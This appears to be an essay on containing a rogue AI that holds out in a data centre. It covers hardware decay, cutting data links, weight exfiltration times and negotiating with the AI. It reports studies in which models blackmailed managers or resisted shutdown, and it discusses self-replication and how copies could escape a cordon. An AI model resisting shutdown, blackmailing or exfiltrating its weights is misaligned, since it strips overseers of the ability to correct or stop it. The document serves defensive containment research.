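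*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models what would happen if one country destroyed much of another's AI hardware. Even when the strikes destroyed 90% of it, the victim soon made up most of the loss because it kept installing new machines. Repeated strikes on each new batch worked much better. The essay concludes that how much attackers destroy matters less than whether the other side can replace it. This gives some reason to value a cordon, which stops replacements from getting in, while air strikes alone do not. The model covers whole countries racing to develop AI, though, so we can't use it to estimate how long a single refuge would remain dangerous.

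The danger from one server depends heavily on its data links. If the AI still had a link, it could use the server to write messages, direct people or control machines elsewhere that drew their power from outside the cordon. Restricting the refuge's electricity would then limit only a small part of what the AI could do. If the besieger had cut every link, the AI could affect only the site, through its doors, cameras, keepers and any mobile machines.

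A besieger in that position would have contained the AI but not neutralized it, so someone would still have to go in and deal with the drives. An assault would be safer once the AI had only one server and no links, and the besieger could first spend a few weeks mapping the tunnels and persuading the keepers to come out.

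## Computers that run for years without repair

An AI refuge with plenty of fuel and cooling would still lose accelerators as they broke down, and a cordon would keep out spare parts and outside technicians. The besieger could wait until too few accelerators were left to run the AI. The length of the wait would depend on how often accelerators fail permanently and how well the AI could manage with those that remained.

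### The training of Llama 3

Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 accelerators at once. All of them had to keep in step, so one fault could stop the whole computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped 466 times during a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Faulty accelerators caused 148 of the unexpected stops, which is 35%, although the paper prints 30.1%. Faults in the accelerators' fast memory caused another 72. Meta also counted 54 software bugs, 35 problems with network switches and cables, and 32 cases of unplanned maintenance. Power supplies caused only three stops.

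If each of the 220 faults in accelerators and their memory had ruined one accelerator, Meta would have lost 1.3% of them in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. The real loss was probably lower, because some faults go away after a reset.

Only three of the stops required significant intervention by Meta's engineers, and software handled the rest. But software can only restart a program or move the work to another server, not replace a burnt-out chip, so we can't tell from that figure how long the machines would have lasted without technicians.

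*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job that used about 32,000 accelerators. With eight accelerators to a server, the equivalent rate for the Llama 3 run was about 3.8, so interruptions became about 40% less frequent if Meta counted them the same way both times. Memory faults were now the largest cause, at 23%. Faults in the accelerators' computing circuits fell to 7%, partly because Meta removed malfunctioning accelerators more aggressively.

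### Faults that a restart can clear

*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) shows why interruptions are a poor measure of permanent damage. Lablup and four other companies monitored 504 Nvidia accelerators in 2025 and recorded 17 failures in 55 days. If every failure had destroyed an accelerator, the annual loss would have been about 22%. But ten of the failures came with error codes for which Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the accelerator or rebooting the server.

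Restarting doesn't always fix a machine, and some machines fail repeatedly. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, sometimes because it had become slow. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong arithmetic to seven machines, though each investigation took several hours to several days. An occupant that could identify its bad machines could stop using them and lose little.

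Newer accelerators can also make small repairs to themselves, such as replacing faulty memory with a spare row of cells. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,168 accelerators at the University of Illinois over 855 days, during which servers were available 99.5% of the time. That record depended on engineers who watched for faults and rebooted machines. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset.

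Other operators rely more on outside repair, which would not be available inside a cordon. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, where many cases needed the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a site with about 2,000 accelerators where the main limit on repairing servers was the schedule of the outside firms that serviced the accelerators.

### Two years on the seabed

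In spring 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel capsule containing 864 servers to the seabed, 117 feet below the surface, off Orkney in Scotland. This was the second phase of Project Natick, a test of underwater data centres. Nobody could reach the servers until the company raised the capsule on 9 July 2020.

Microsoft reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate it saw on land. The comparison group on land used the same components, according to AIwire (2020). Microsoft's account mentions only "a handful" of failed servers, while ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight. Eight failures would be just under 1% in two years, which implies about 7% on land over the same period.

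Microsoft's engineers suggested two main reasons: the capsule held dry nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and nobody was inside to knock components while replacing others. The test could not show how much each contributed, because the capsule had both at once. The sea also kept the temperature steady.

A besieger who kept technicians out of a data hall would stop repairs, but might also remove one cause of failure. The result may not fully apply to an AI refuge, because the capsule held ordinary cloud servers, and accelerators run hotter and fail more often. Microsoft also chose the conditions in advance, whereas a hall under bombardment could fill with dust and damp.

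### What is left after ten years

Suppose an AI refuge has 1,000 accelerators and no replacements, and 9% of those still working fail each year. About 754 would still be working after three years (1,000 × 0.91³), and about 389 after ten.

Servers would fail much faster if each needed all eight of its accelerators. The chance that all eight last a year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. After three years, only about 13 of the 125 servers would still have a full set, and after ten years probably none would. A keeper who could move accelerators between servers could fill 94 servers after three years, using the 754 accelerators that still worked.

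Software could partly make up for the lack of repair staff. *FailSafe* (2025) presents a system that keeps a model running on the remaining accelerators after one fails, as long as the model still fits in their memory. The accelerators in Lablup's study have 192 gigabytes each, so six could hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights, with little room to spare. In the example, about 86 of the 125 servers would have at least six working accelerators after three years, and about five after ten.

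The 9% is only a rough estimate, and the published alternatives differ widely:

| Assumed rate of loss | Left of 1,000 after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Chance that all eight in a server last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over three years | 950 | 843 | 87% |
| 9% a year | 754 | 389 | 47% |
| One failure per 50,000 hours of running | 591 | 173 | 25% |

The lowest rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The blogger Goedecke reads a study of its accelerators as showing that over 95% of those in the best-cooled positions survived three years. By six years, survival in some of those positions had dropped to just over 60%, so accelerators may wear out faster as they age. The ten-year figures in the table assume a constant rate, so they are probably too high.

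Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the 50,000 hours as an illustration, not a measurement. An unnamed Google specialist gave a much shorter life of one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. That remark is secondhand, and Titan's record is evidence against it. If the specialist were right, a hall running at full load would have few accelerators left after three years.

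IBM's figures fit the middle row fairly well if IBM counted whole servers. If 9% of accelerators fail each year, about 6% of servers with eight accelerators would lose at least one in a month, slightly above the top of IBM's range.

An occupant that was saving fuel might run only one server and keep the other 124 as spares. Operators of large computing jobs already keep spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spares for 60 working servers because hardware failed almost every week. If 9% of accelerators fail each year, a server runs for about 16 months on average before it loses its first one. If idle servers did not age, 125 of them used one after another would last more than 160 years. Idle servers do age, and the pumps, fans and generators they depend on would probably fail long before that, but a besieger still could not expect to outlast the accelerators.

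A siege wears down wounded people much sooner than it wears down unrepaired computers. An untreated wound can become infected within days. At the worst death rate that soldiers reported from the Azovstal steelworks, the whole garrison would have been dead in under twelve weeks. In a hall with 2,449 accelerators, one for each person who came out of the steelworks, about 50 would fail in that time.

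Hardware failures would do more harm to an occupant that was training a new model, because one fault can stop every accelerator in the job. Salpekar and colleagues expect a job on 100,000 accelerators to fail every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to restart, which leaves only 44% of the time for useful work. Their method raises this to 80% by letting the unaffected groups of accelerators continue. A fault elsewhere in the hall would hardly affect an occupant that only ran a finished model on a few servers.

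The besieger might be able to make the computers fail sooner. Titan's accelerators didn't last as long where the air reaching them was warmer, so damaging part of the cooling could shorten the life of the accelerators still running in the refuge. Repeatedly cutting and restoring the power would also strain the hardware, because parts expand as they heat and shrink as they cool. But the AI would be active again each time the power came back, so a besieger who could cut the power would usually do better to leave it off.

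### What robots could repair in 2026

In 2026, robots could do only some of the simpler repairs that an AI refuge without keepers would need.

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes trials of robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat loose parts and cut power to equipment. tbreak adds that they are slower than human technicians, need time to recharge and have trouble with cables on the floor. People have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. Another robot inspects equipment for failures, but its camera can't distinguish red indicator lights from green ones. According to Techstrong IT, Meta has also found robots unsuited to the extensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 AI server racks.

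Robots have managed harder tasks under controlled conditions. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch used with Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn have trained robots to assemble test units for the GB300, and ServerNews reports that the robots connected cables successfully 90 to 95% of the time. Each unit has four of these cables, so if the success rate applies to each one separately, a robot would connect all four on the first try 66 to 81% of the time. Factory staff can correct the failures, but in a hall without people, a bent pin might put a server out of use permanently.

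Microsoft researchers have written that a fully self-maintaining data centre is "many years away". Equipment built for robots could bring that closer. In September 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank announced a server rack without cables. According to Robotics and Automation News, the design should let robots install servers and swap faulty ones. A besieger would therefore want to know what kind of racks and how many robots the hall contained.

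Many of the robots already in data centres are there for security. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) describes machines that patrol the sites. They could warn an AI occupant about soldiers in a tunnel, but they could not fit a new power supply.

### How long weights last without power

How long a suspended AI's weights stay readable depends on the type of storage.

Flash drives, which most new servers use, hold data as electric charge that slowly leaks away when the power is off. According to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*, the industry standard requires business drives to keep their data for at least three months at 40°C, and consumer drives for a year at 30°C. The three-month minimum applies to a drive that has reached the limit of its rated wear, according to Dell's *PowerEdge*. A new drive can typically keep its data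 for up to five years, according to a manufacturer's datasheet, *Data Retention*.

An AI refuge's drives might keep their data longer than the minimum. Writing wears out flash, but a file of weights rarely changes once it is on the drive. Heat makes the stored charge leak faster, but after the servers stopped, a hall deep in rock would cool towards the temperature of the ground, which in most places is well below 30°C.

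A brief return of power could also undo months of waiting. IBM advises customers who shut down a flash storage system to switch it on again for at least two weeks after every two months without power. The besiegers would have to keep out even a generator too small to run the accelerators, because it might be enough to refresh the drives.

Hard disks and tape store data as magnetism, which does not leak away as the charge in flash memory does. Tape manufacturers commonly rate their cartridges for up to 30 years in cool, dry storage. Hard disks have no comparable guarantee. A disk that has stood idle for years may fail to spin, but a laboratory might still recover its data. Microsoft is developing glass storage meant to keep data for thousands of years.

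The besieger would have to wait until every copy of the weights on the site had become unreadable, and nobody outside could tell whether that had happened. Suppose 20 drives each hold a full copy, and each drive has an even chance of becoming unreadable within five years. If the drives fail independently, the chance that all 20 become unreadable in that time is about one in a million. The true chance would be higher, because damp or heat could ruin many drives together.

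### Going in to find the drives

Waiting could take years and prove nothing, so people would eventually have to go in to get the drives and tapes. They would be safer if they waited until the site's batteries had run down, because its cameras, electric locks and robots would also have stopped. They would first need to disconnect the generators and any remaining batteries so that nobody could restart the servers while they worked.

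The team would also have to test the air. Nitrogen, which filled Microsoft's capsule, has no smell and suffocates people without warning. Filter masks would not help, as with smoke in a tunnel, so the team would need to carry its own air.

The weights could be in the servers, in separate storage cabinets, on backup tapes or on a loose drive in a keeper's bag. Lablup's 63 servers shared a storage system that could hold more than 2,000 copies of a one-terabyte file. If the 125 servers in the earlier example had ten drives each, the team would need about 42 hours to remove all 1,250 at two minutes a drive, before it started on the cabinets.

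Destroying the data also takes care. Magnets that erase disks and tape have no effect on flash, and overwriting a flash drive can leave fragments of data in spare areas that the computer cannot reach. Shredding works on disks, tape and flash if the pieces are small enough, but it also destroys any record of where the occupant had sent its weights, so investigators might want to examine some of the drives first. Until they finished, the besieger would have to guard those drives and keep them away from any computer that could run the model.

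## Cutting the links when copies may exist elsewhere

Destroying every drive in an AI refuge would eliminate the AI only if no copy of its weights had left the site. An AI can send out a copy while the original stays in place, so the escape doesn't weaken the refuge, and guards at the gate wouldn't see it happen. Human fighters have to leave in person. When four Hamas men escaped near Rafah in January 2026, the tunnels had four fewer defenders, and the Israelis could at least look for the men who had left.

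### How long a copy takes to leave

One terabyte, enough for a model with a trillion weights, is 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, sending it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The speed of the link makes an enormous difference:

| Speed of the link | Time to send one terabyte | Share sent in the first hour |
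|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 45% |
| 10 megabits a second | Over nine days | Under 0.5% |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | Almost none |

A besieger who surrounded a site with a one-gigabit line and cut the line three hours later could be too late to stop the occupant from sending out a copy of its weights. If the site had only a ten-megabit satellite link, the besieger could arrive on Monday, find the dish on Friday and still interrupt the transfer before it was half done, leaving an incomplete file that would not work as a model. Large data centres often have lines as fast as the one in the top row, and the besieger would have to cut those before the occupant had any reason to start sending.

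All these times are counted from when the occupant starts, which could be weeks before anyone surrounds the site. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organisation RAND, warns that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. If the cordon closes late, it may enclose only one of several copies.

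### The data cordon

The besieger should cut the data links before the power. Cutting the power first would warn an occupant with reserve power that it had hours or days left to use its connection.

Cutting the cables may be the easiest part. A single site usually has only a few, and the companies at the other end can disconnect them without sending anyone near the defenders. Satellite dishes and radio links are harder to find, and the besieger may have to jam them. The ordinary cordon still matters because someone could carry out a terabyte drive in a pocket. Soldiers who let technicians out under safe passage would have to search them for storage devices, which they would be unlikely to think of doing with people leaving a besieged town.

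Network companies often record how much data a customer sends. If a line had carried only 50 gigabytes since the AI took over the site, a full copy could not have left through it. These records would be much less useful at a busy commercial data centre that sends out many terabytes a day, mostly encrypted. They also cover only the lines the besieger knows about.

A cordon can therefore show that a copy probably did not leave, but can rarely prove it. Besiegers of human fighters can count prisoners and bodies against an estimate of the garrison, though those counts were rough at Adzhimushkay and Rafah. Besiegers of an AI refuge have no such estimate of how many copies of a file existed at the start.

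Closing the links also stops investigators from watching where the traffic goes, which may lead them to other copies. But watching a fast link for long would be too risky, since the AI might send out its weights in the meantime. Investigators would do better to cut the link and collect the network companies' records afterwards.

### What remains once an AI has spread

If the cordon came too late, the authorities would face a problem closer to the one Vermeer (2025) analysed for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He then looked for technical measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and listed the assumptions that would have to hold for each to work. He tested nothing, and he calls the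 analysis preliminary.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and many data centres are similar. Each explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first one for an attack and retaliate. Damage to power grids could also leave people less able to fight the AI.

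Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet, which could be done in several ways:

- The large networks at the core of the internet could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly everything would become unreachable, but many of these networks belong to companies outside the United States, and almost all of them would have to act at the same time.
- Governments could disable the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Many computers keep their own records of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and software does not need the names as people do.
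- Engineers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet, of which there are more than 1,000, and the undersea cables, of which more than 600 are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest meeting points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private lines would still carry the rest.

He concludes that a shutdown would at best contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

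Vermeer's last option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find it and remove it. He considers these tools more likely to work than his other options, but nobody has built them. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to beat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

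None of this counts against besieging a refuge, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out "more-localized technical options", such as cutting the power to data centres, as well as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade an AI. He leaves out the local measures because they cannot reach an AI that is everywhere, not because they fail where they are used. He writes that cutting the power to a region or a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse if the authorities know which sites to target.

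The problems that make a global shutdown difficult are also much smaller at one site. The internet survives damage because data can take many routes, but a refuge has only the routes that run into it. A besieger needs a few network companies to cooperate, perhaps all in one country, and disconnecting the site need not affect anyone else unless the AI shares it with ordinary customers. The pulse would be a bad choice against an underground hall because rock would weaken it, and the besieger could simply cut the cables most likely to carry it inside.

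A hunter/killer AI would be hard to use in a siege, because it could not enter a refuge that the besieger had disconnected unless someone reopened a link or carried it in. Soldiers who could reach the servers could remove the drives and would not need it. It might be more useful for finding copies of the besieged AI on other people's computers.

### From one site to many

Gruetzemacher covers the local measures that Vermeer leaves out, though he was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, so the two sources are not fully independent. The infrastructure he says an advanced AI depends on includes data centres, power, networks, autonomous robots and production. He argues that an AI needs all of these to operate worldwide, but that some of them may be enough to survive in one place. A refuge with a stock of spare servers could go without factories for years, so cutting its network, power and cooling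 would work faster.

He sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt:

- **Class 0** goes no further than disrupting a single data centre. It includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, disconnecting networks or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down power and production across wide areas. It could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where people are about to lose control for good.

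The siege of one refuge belongs in Class 0. The class describes the effect on everyone else, not how hard the siege would be. Troops could spend months outside a mountain without cutting off any households.

He expects a sharp jump after that. He thinks that if closing one data centre could not contain an incident, the AI would probably be running in many places, so authorities would rarely need to close only two or three. He cites no cases, and none exist. The argument is convincing for an AI that has sent copies out over the internet, because nothing would limit it to a few sites. It is weaker for an AI that has taken over one organisation's computers. If the UAE disperses its planned campus, for example, an AI in control of it might occupy five or six known buildings, and closing those would not require a national blackout.

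The cordon is most valuable during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window. This is the short period when a capable AI has escaped control but still depends on hardware the authorities can identify, because it has not yet set up anywhere else. A besieger who acts then may have to deal with only one building. Later, the same AI could require the measures in Class 1 or 2, with the harm they would do.

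Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the same distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They write that shutting down an AI is technically fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could do it if the AI has spread widely across personal computers.

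Barnett and colleagues give this judgement in a short appendix and do not test it. It also seems to concern data centres whose owners would cooperate, or at least not fight. Stored fuel, thick rock and loyal keepers could make even one data centre hard to shut down. The comparison still holds because a besieger knows where a defended data hall is, whereas Barnett and colleagues think tracking down copies on scattered machines could be effectively impossible.

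### How well AI models can copy themselves

The data cordon is more urgent if an AI could set up a working copy outside. Besides the file, the copy would need computers to run on and continued access to them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the skills involved. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts across 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. The models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

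The 60% score comes from testing the steps separately, in a sealed environment with simulated versions of some outside services, so it is not the chance that a model could copy itself. If an AI had to complete four independent steps, with a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. In reality a failed attempt might alert somebody, and the simplified tests do not measure how often that would happen. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being prompted.

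Later evidence is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models completed every step of self-replication in tests, including breaking into the machine that received the copy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, compares two 2025 studies with conflicting findings. It calls the evidence speculative and finds that neither study shows an AI replicating over a sustained period, without human help, against realistic obstacles. AI agents under test reached outside systems in several incidents in 2026, including in 10 of 122 runs of one test described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

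The tests may understate the danger from a refuge. The newest models that AISI covered date from October 2025, and models have improved since. An AI in a refuge would also already have its own weights, which models have to obtain in the tests, and it might have human accomplices outside the cordon. On the other hand, real companies may notice a strange customer or an intruder that simulated companies would miss. It would be unwise to plan a siege assuming that no copy could have been set up elsewhere, but there is no good evidence yet that an AI could keep a copy running for long while people were looking for it.

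### If a copy is already out

Some copies elsewhere may be legitimate. The company that trained the model probably has the weights and may be running them for customers in several countries. Those copies need not be resisting anyone, but they have the same weights as the occupant. The besieger would therefore want to know whether they might behave the same way, and might ask the company to switch them off in the meantime. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, nobody could recall them. Destroying the drives in the refuge would then remove one hostile installation, but the model would remain as available as before.

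If a cyberattack that seemed to come from the refuge continued for a week after its last cable was cut, the besieger might suspect that a hostile copy was responsible. But it could also be the work of a criminal group, a foreign government, or a program the occupant had left running elsewhere. In a RAND exercise, people played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

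A copy needs accelerators to run on, so authorities who know where accelerators are have a list of places to search. Barnett and colleagues consider tracking shipments of these chips and monitoring data centres technically ready to use. They rate making chips verify their own location and monitoring consumers' computers much lower. They also suggest identity checks for cloud customers and publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI. A list of accelerators would be most useful if it already existed when the siege began.

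Even if another copy exists, the siege would still deny the AI a defended hall of accelerators. But the besieger would have more reason to capture the drives intact than to bomb the hall or fill it with concrete. Investigators can learn little about escaped human fighters from what they leave behind, whereas a seized drive would contain the model the authorities were hunting. Researchers could study it on machines with no outside connection to learn how the other copies might act.

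The biggest difference is when the besieger can stop. Cutting the links and the power can contain the AI, but neutralizing it means dealing with every copy that could run again outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher recommends measures that reset quickly for accidents, but says that measures against a hostile AI should stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. He mentions that authorities could leave some measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Doing this across a whole country would be ruinous, and he doubts that anyone would do it short of an extreme disaster. A besieger could afford to do it in one data hall, removing every machine and cable and then installing new ones or leaving it empty.

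The harder decision is when to stop searching outside the refuge. Soldiers can leave a hall once it is empty, but nobody can say when the search for a hidden file is complete. Gruetzemacher's paper leaves out detection and verification, so it offers no test for this. A government might have to settle for keeping watch on the places where a copy could run.

### Leaving a slow line open

A besieger who wants to talk to the occupant could leave it a slow connection. At ten kilobits a second, the slowest speed in the table, a line can carry about 1,250 characters of plain text a second, far more than anyone can read, but a terabyte would take about 25 years to pass through it. The besieger would have to set the limit in equipment outside the refuge, where the occupant could not change it.

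Such a line would stop the AI from sending out its weights, but not from sending instructions. A short message is enough to direct an accomplice or another machine, so the line should end at a screen in the besieger's headquarters and connect to nothing else. The AI could still try to persuade the people reading the screen. AISI has found that larger and more capable models are better at changing people's minds in conversation. The besieger might therefore want several people to read every message, and none of them to control the power supply.

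## Whether an AI would negotiate or give up

A slow communication line into the refuge would let the besieger offer terms, but this would end the siege only if the AI preferred the terms to holding out. No AI has faced that choice. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI models learned that they were about to be shut down or replaced.

### Models that learned of their own shutdown

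In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI acts harmfully to protect itself or pursue its own aims. The researchers put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario described by The Decoder, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was also having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

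Blackmail is a crude form of bargaining, because the model offered silence in return for staying in operation. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and turned to harmful ones when it had no other options.

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a script switch them off in the middle of a job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that using the command again would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

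An instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Models released in 2026 mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work, taken from two sets of programming tasks and from real developers' sessions. The seven models tested could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply about 2% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set of tasks, at 11.7%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 almost always stopped. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%.

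The soldiers at Azovstal accepted the order to surrender because it came from their commander-in-chief. An AI that could not tell a real order from a trick might ignore both. Signing the order would help only if the AI still accepted the signer's authority, and even then it might not comply. In the tests based on developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

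### Whether the prompts cause the resistance

Some researchers think the resistance comes mostly from contrived or unclear prompts. Thorstad points out that Palisade's models had a job to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude 4 took the blackmail prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

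Palisade replied, as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that stricter wording often reduced resistance without ending it, and that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. The newer tests partly support this. Outside judges found the tests based on developers' sessions harder to recognise as tests, and the models still failed to comply in 1.4% of them. But 1.4% is far below 96%, so the artificial scenarios probably exaggerate how often an ordinary model would resist.

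An AI in a refuge would already have defied a shutdown, so it would not be a typical model. A low average rate of resistance suggests that refuges would be rare, but it is weak evidence of how the AI inside one would behave. A siege is also more like science fiction than office email is. If a model behaves badly because its situation resembles a story, soldiers surrounding a mountain might provoke the same behaviour.

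Better training might not prevent this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. However, Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like the test can hide the problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, and a siege would be unfamiliar to any model.

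The tests also provide little evidence about bargaining, because none of Biyani and colleagues' six stop requests offered the model anything in return for stopping.

### Terms that are better than fighting on

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could avoid the costs by settling first. His model also applies to a siege.

Suppose the two sides are fighting over a prize worth 1, which they could divide. Each side compares the share on offer with what it expects from fighting on, which is its chance of winning minus its costs. Say the defender has a 0.2 chance. For a garrison short of food and medicine, the cost of fighting on might be 0.3:

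0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

Fighting on is worse than getting nothing, so the garrison accepts any terms. An occupant that does not hunger or tire might have a cost of only 0.05:

0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15

The AI would refuse any share below 0.15. The besieger has a 0.8 chance of winning. If its losses from fighting are worth 0.2, it expects a net 0.6 from fighting, so it would concede up to 0.4. Any share for the AI between 0.15 and 0.4 is therefore better for both sides than continuing the siege.

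The table shows how the range changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Least the defender accepts | Most the besieger concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry garrison (chance 0.2, cost 0.3) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Occupant (chance 0.2, cost 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Same occupant, but the siege costs the besieger only 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Same occupant, but its chance has fallen to 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |

An AI's endurance would make it a tougher negotiator but would not rule out a deal. Even an occupant with no costs would demand only 0.2, and a besieger with a cost of 0.2 would still gain by conceding more than that.

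The besieger could still put pressure on an AI that felt no hardship by reducing its chance of winning, perhaps by cutting its links and running down its fuel. But the AI would lose nothing by being suspended, so if it expected somebody to restart it one day, it might still see a chance of success after the fuel ran out.

The numbers are invented, and it is hard to say what prize the two sides would be bargaining over. If the AI wanted to keep running, the besieger could offer it a few hours a day under supervision. If it wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever delete it, there might be nothing to divide. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because the two sides can add payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that even when the prize can't be divided, there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting.

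The model also assumes that the defender has stable preferences. Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance fell from 67% to 2% when Palisade strengthened the wording of one instruction, so it is doubtful that current AI models have stable preferences about shutdown.

### Why a deal could still fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents fail to reach a deal that would suit both. One is that each side has private information and can gain by lying about it. In his example, two sides are dividing $100, and fighting would cost each $20. If each is certain it would win, each demands at least $80, and no division can satisfy both.

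The occupant would know how much fuel it had and whether a copy of itself had left the site, and it would have reason to overstate its fuel and to claim that a copy had escaped. The besieger might overstate its readiness to storm the refuge. Telling the truth could also hurt the occupant, because if it proved that it had six months' fuel, the besieger would know how long to wait.

Fearon's other reason is that one side may expect the other to break its promise. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down, and surrender would be an extreme case of such a shift. Once the occupant handed over its drives, it could do nothing if the besieger broke the agreement. The Azovstal garrison took a similar risk, but Ukraine held Russian prisoners whom Moscow wanted back. An occupant would have no similar leverage over the besieger unless it had a copy elsewhere.

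### What the besieger could offer

The best offer would depend on what the occupant was defending. Some models in the tests seemed to be protecting their work. In the tests based on developers' sessions, models that failed to comply explained about a quarter of the time that the task came first. In all three groups of tests, models were most likely to stop when the message said that the team had cancelled the task. A besieger might therefore get further by telling the occupant that nobody wanted its work any more, or by offering to have somebody finish it. These results are a weak guide, because a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

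If the occupant wanted to go on existing, the besieger could promise to keep its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of models it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company existed. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record its stated preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

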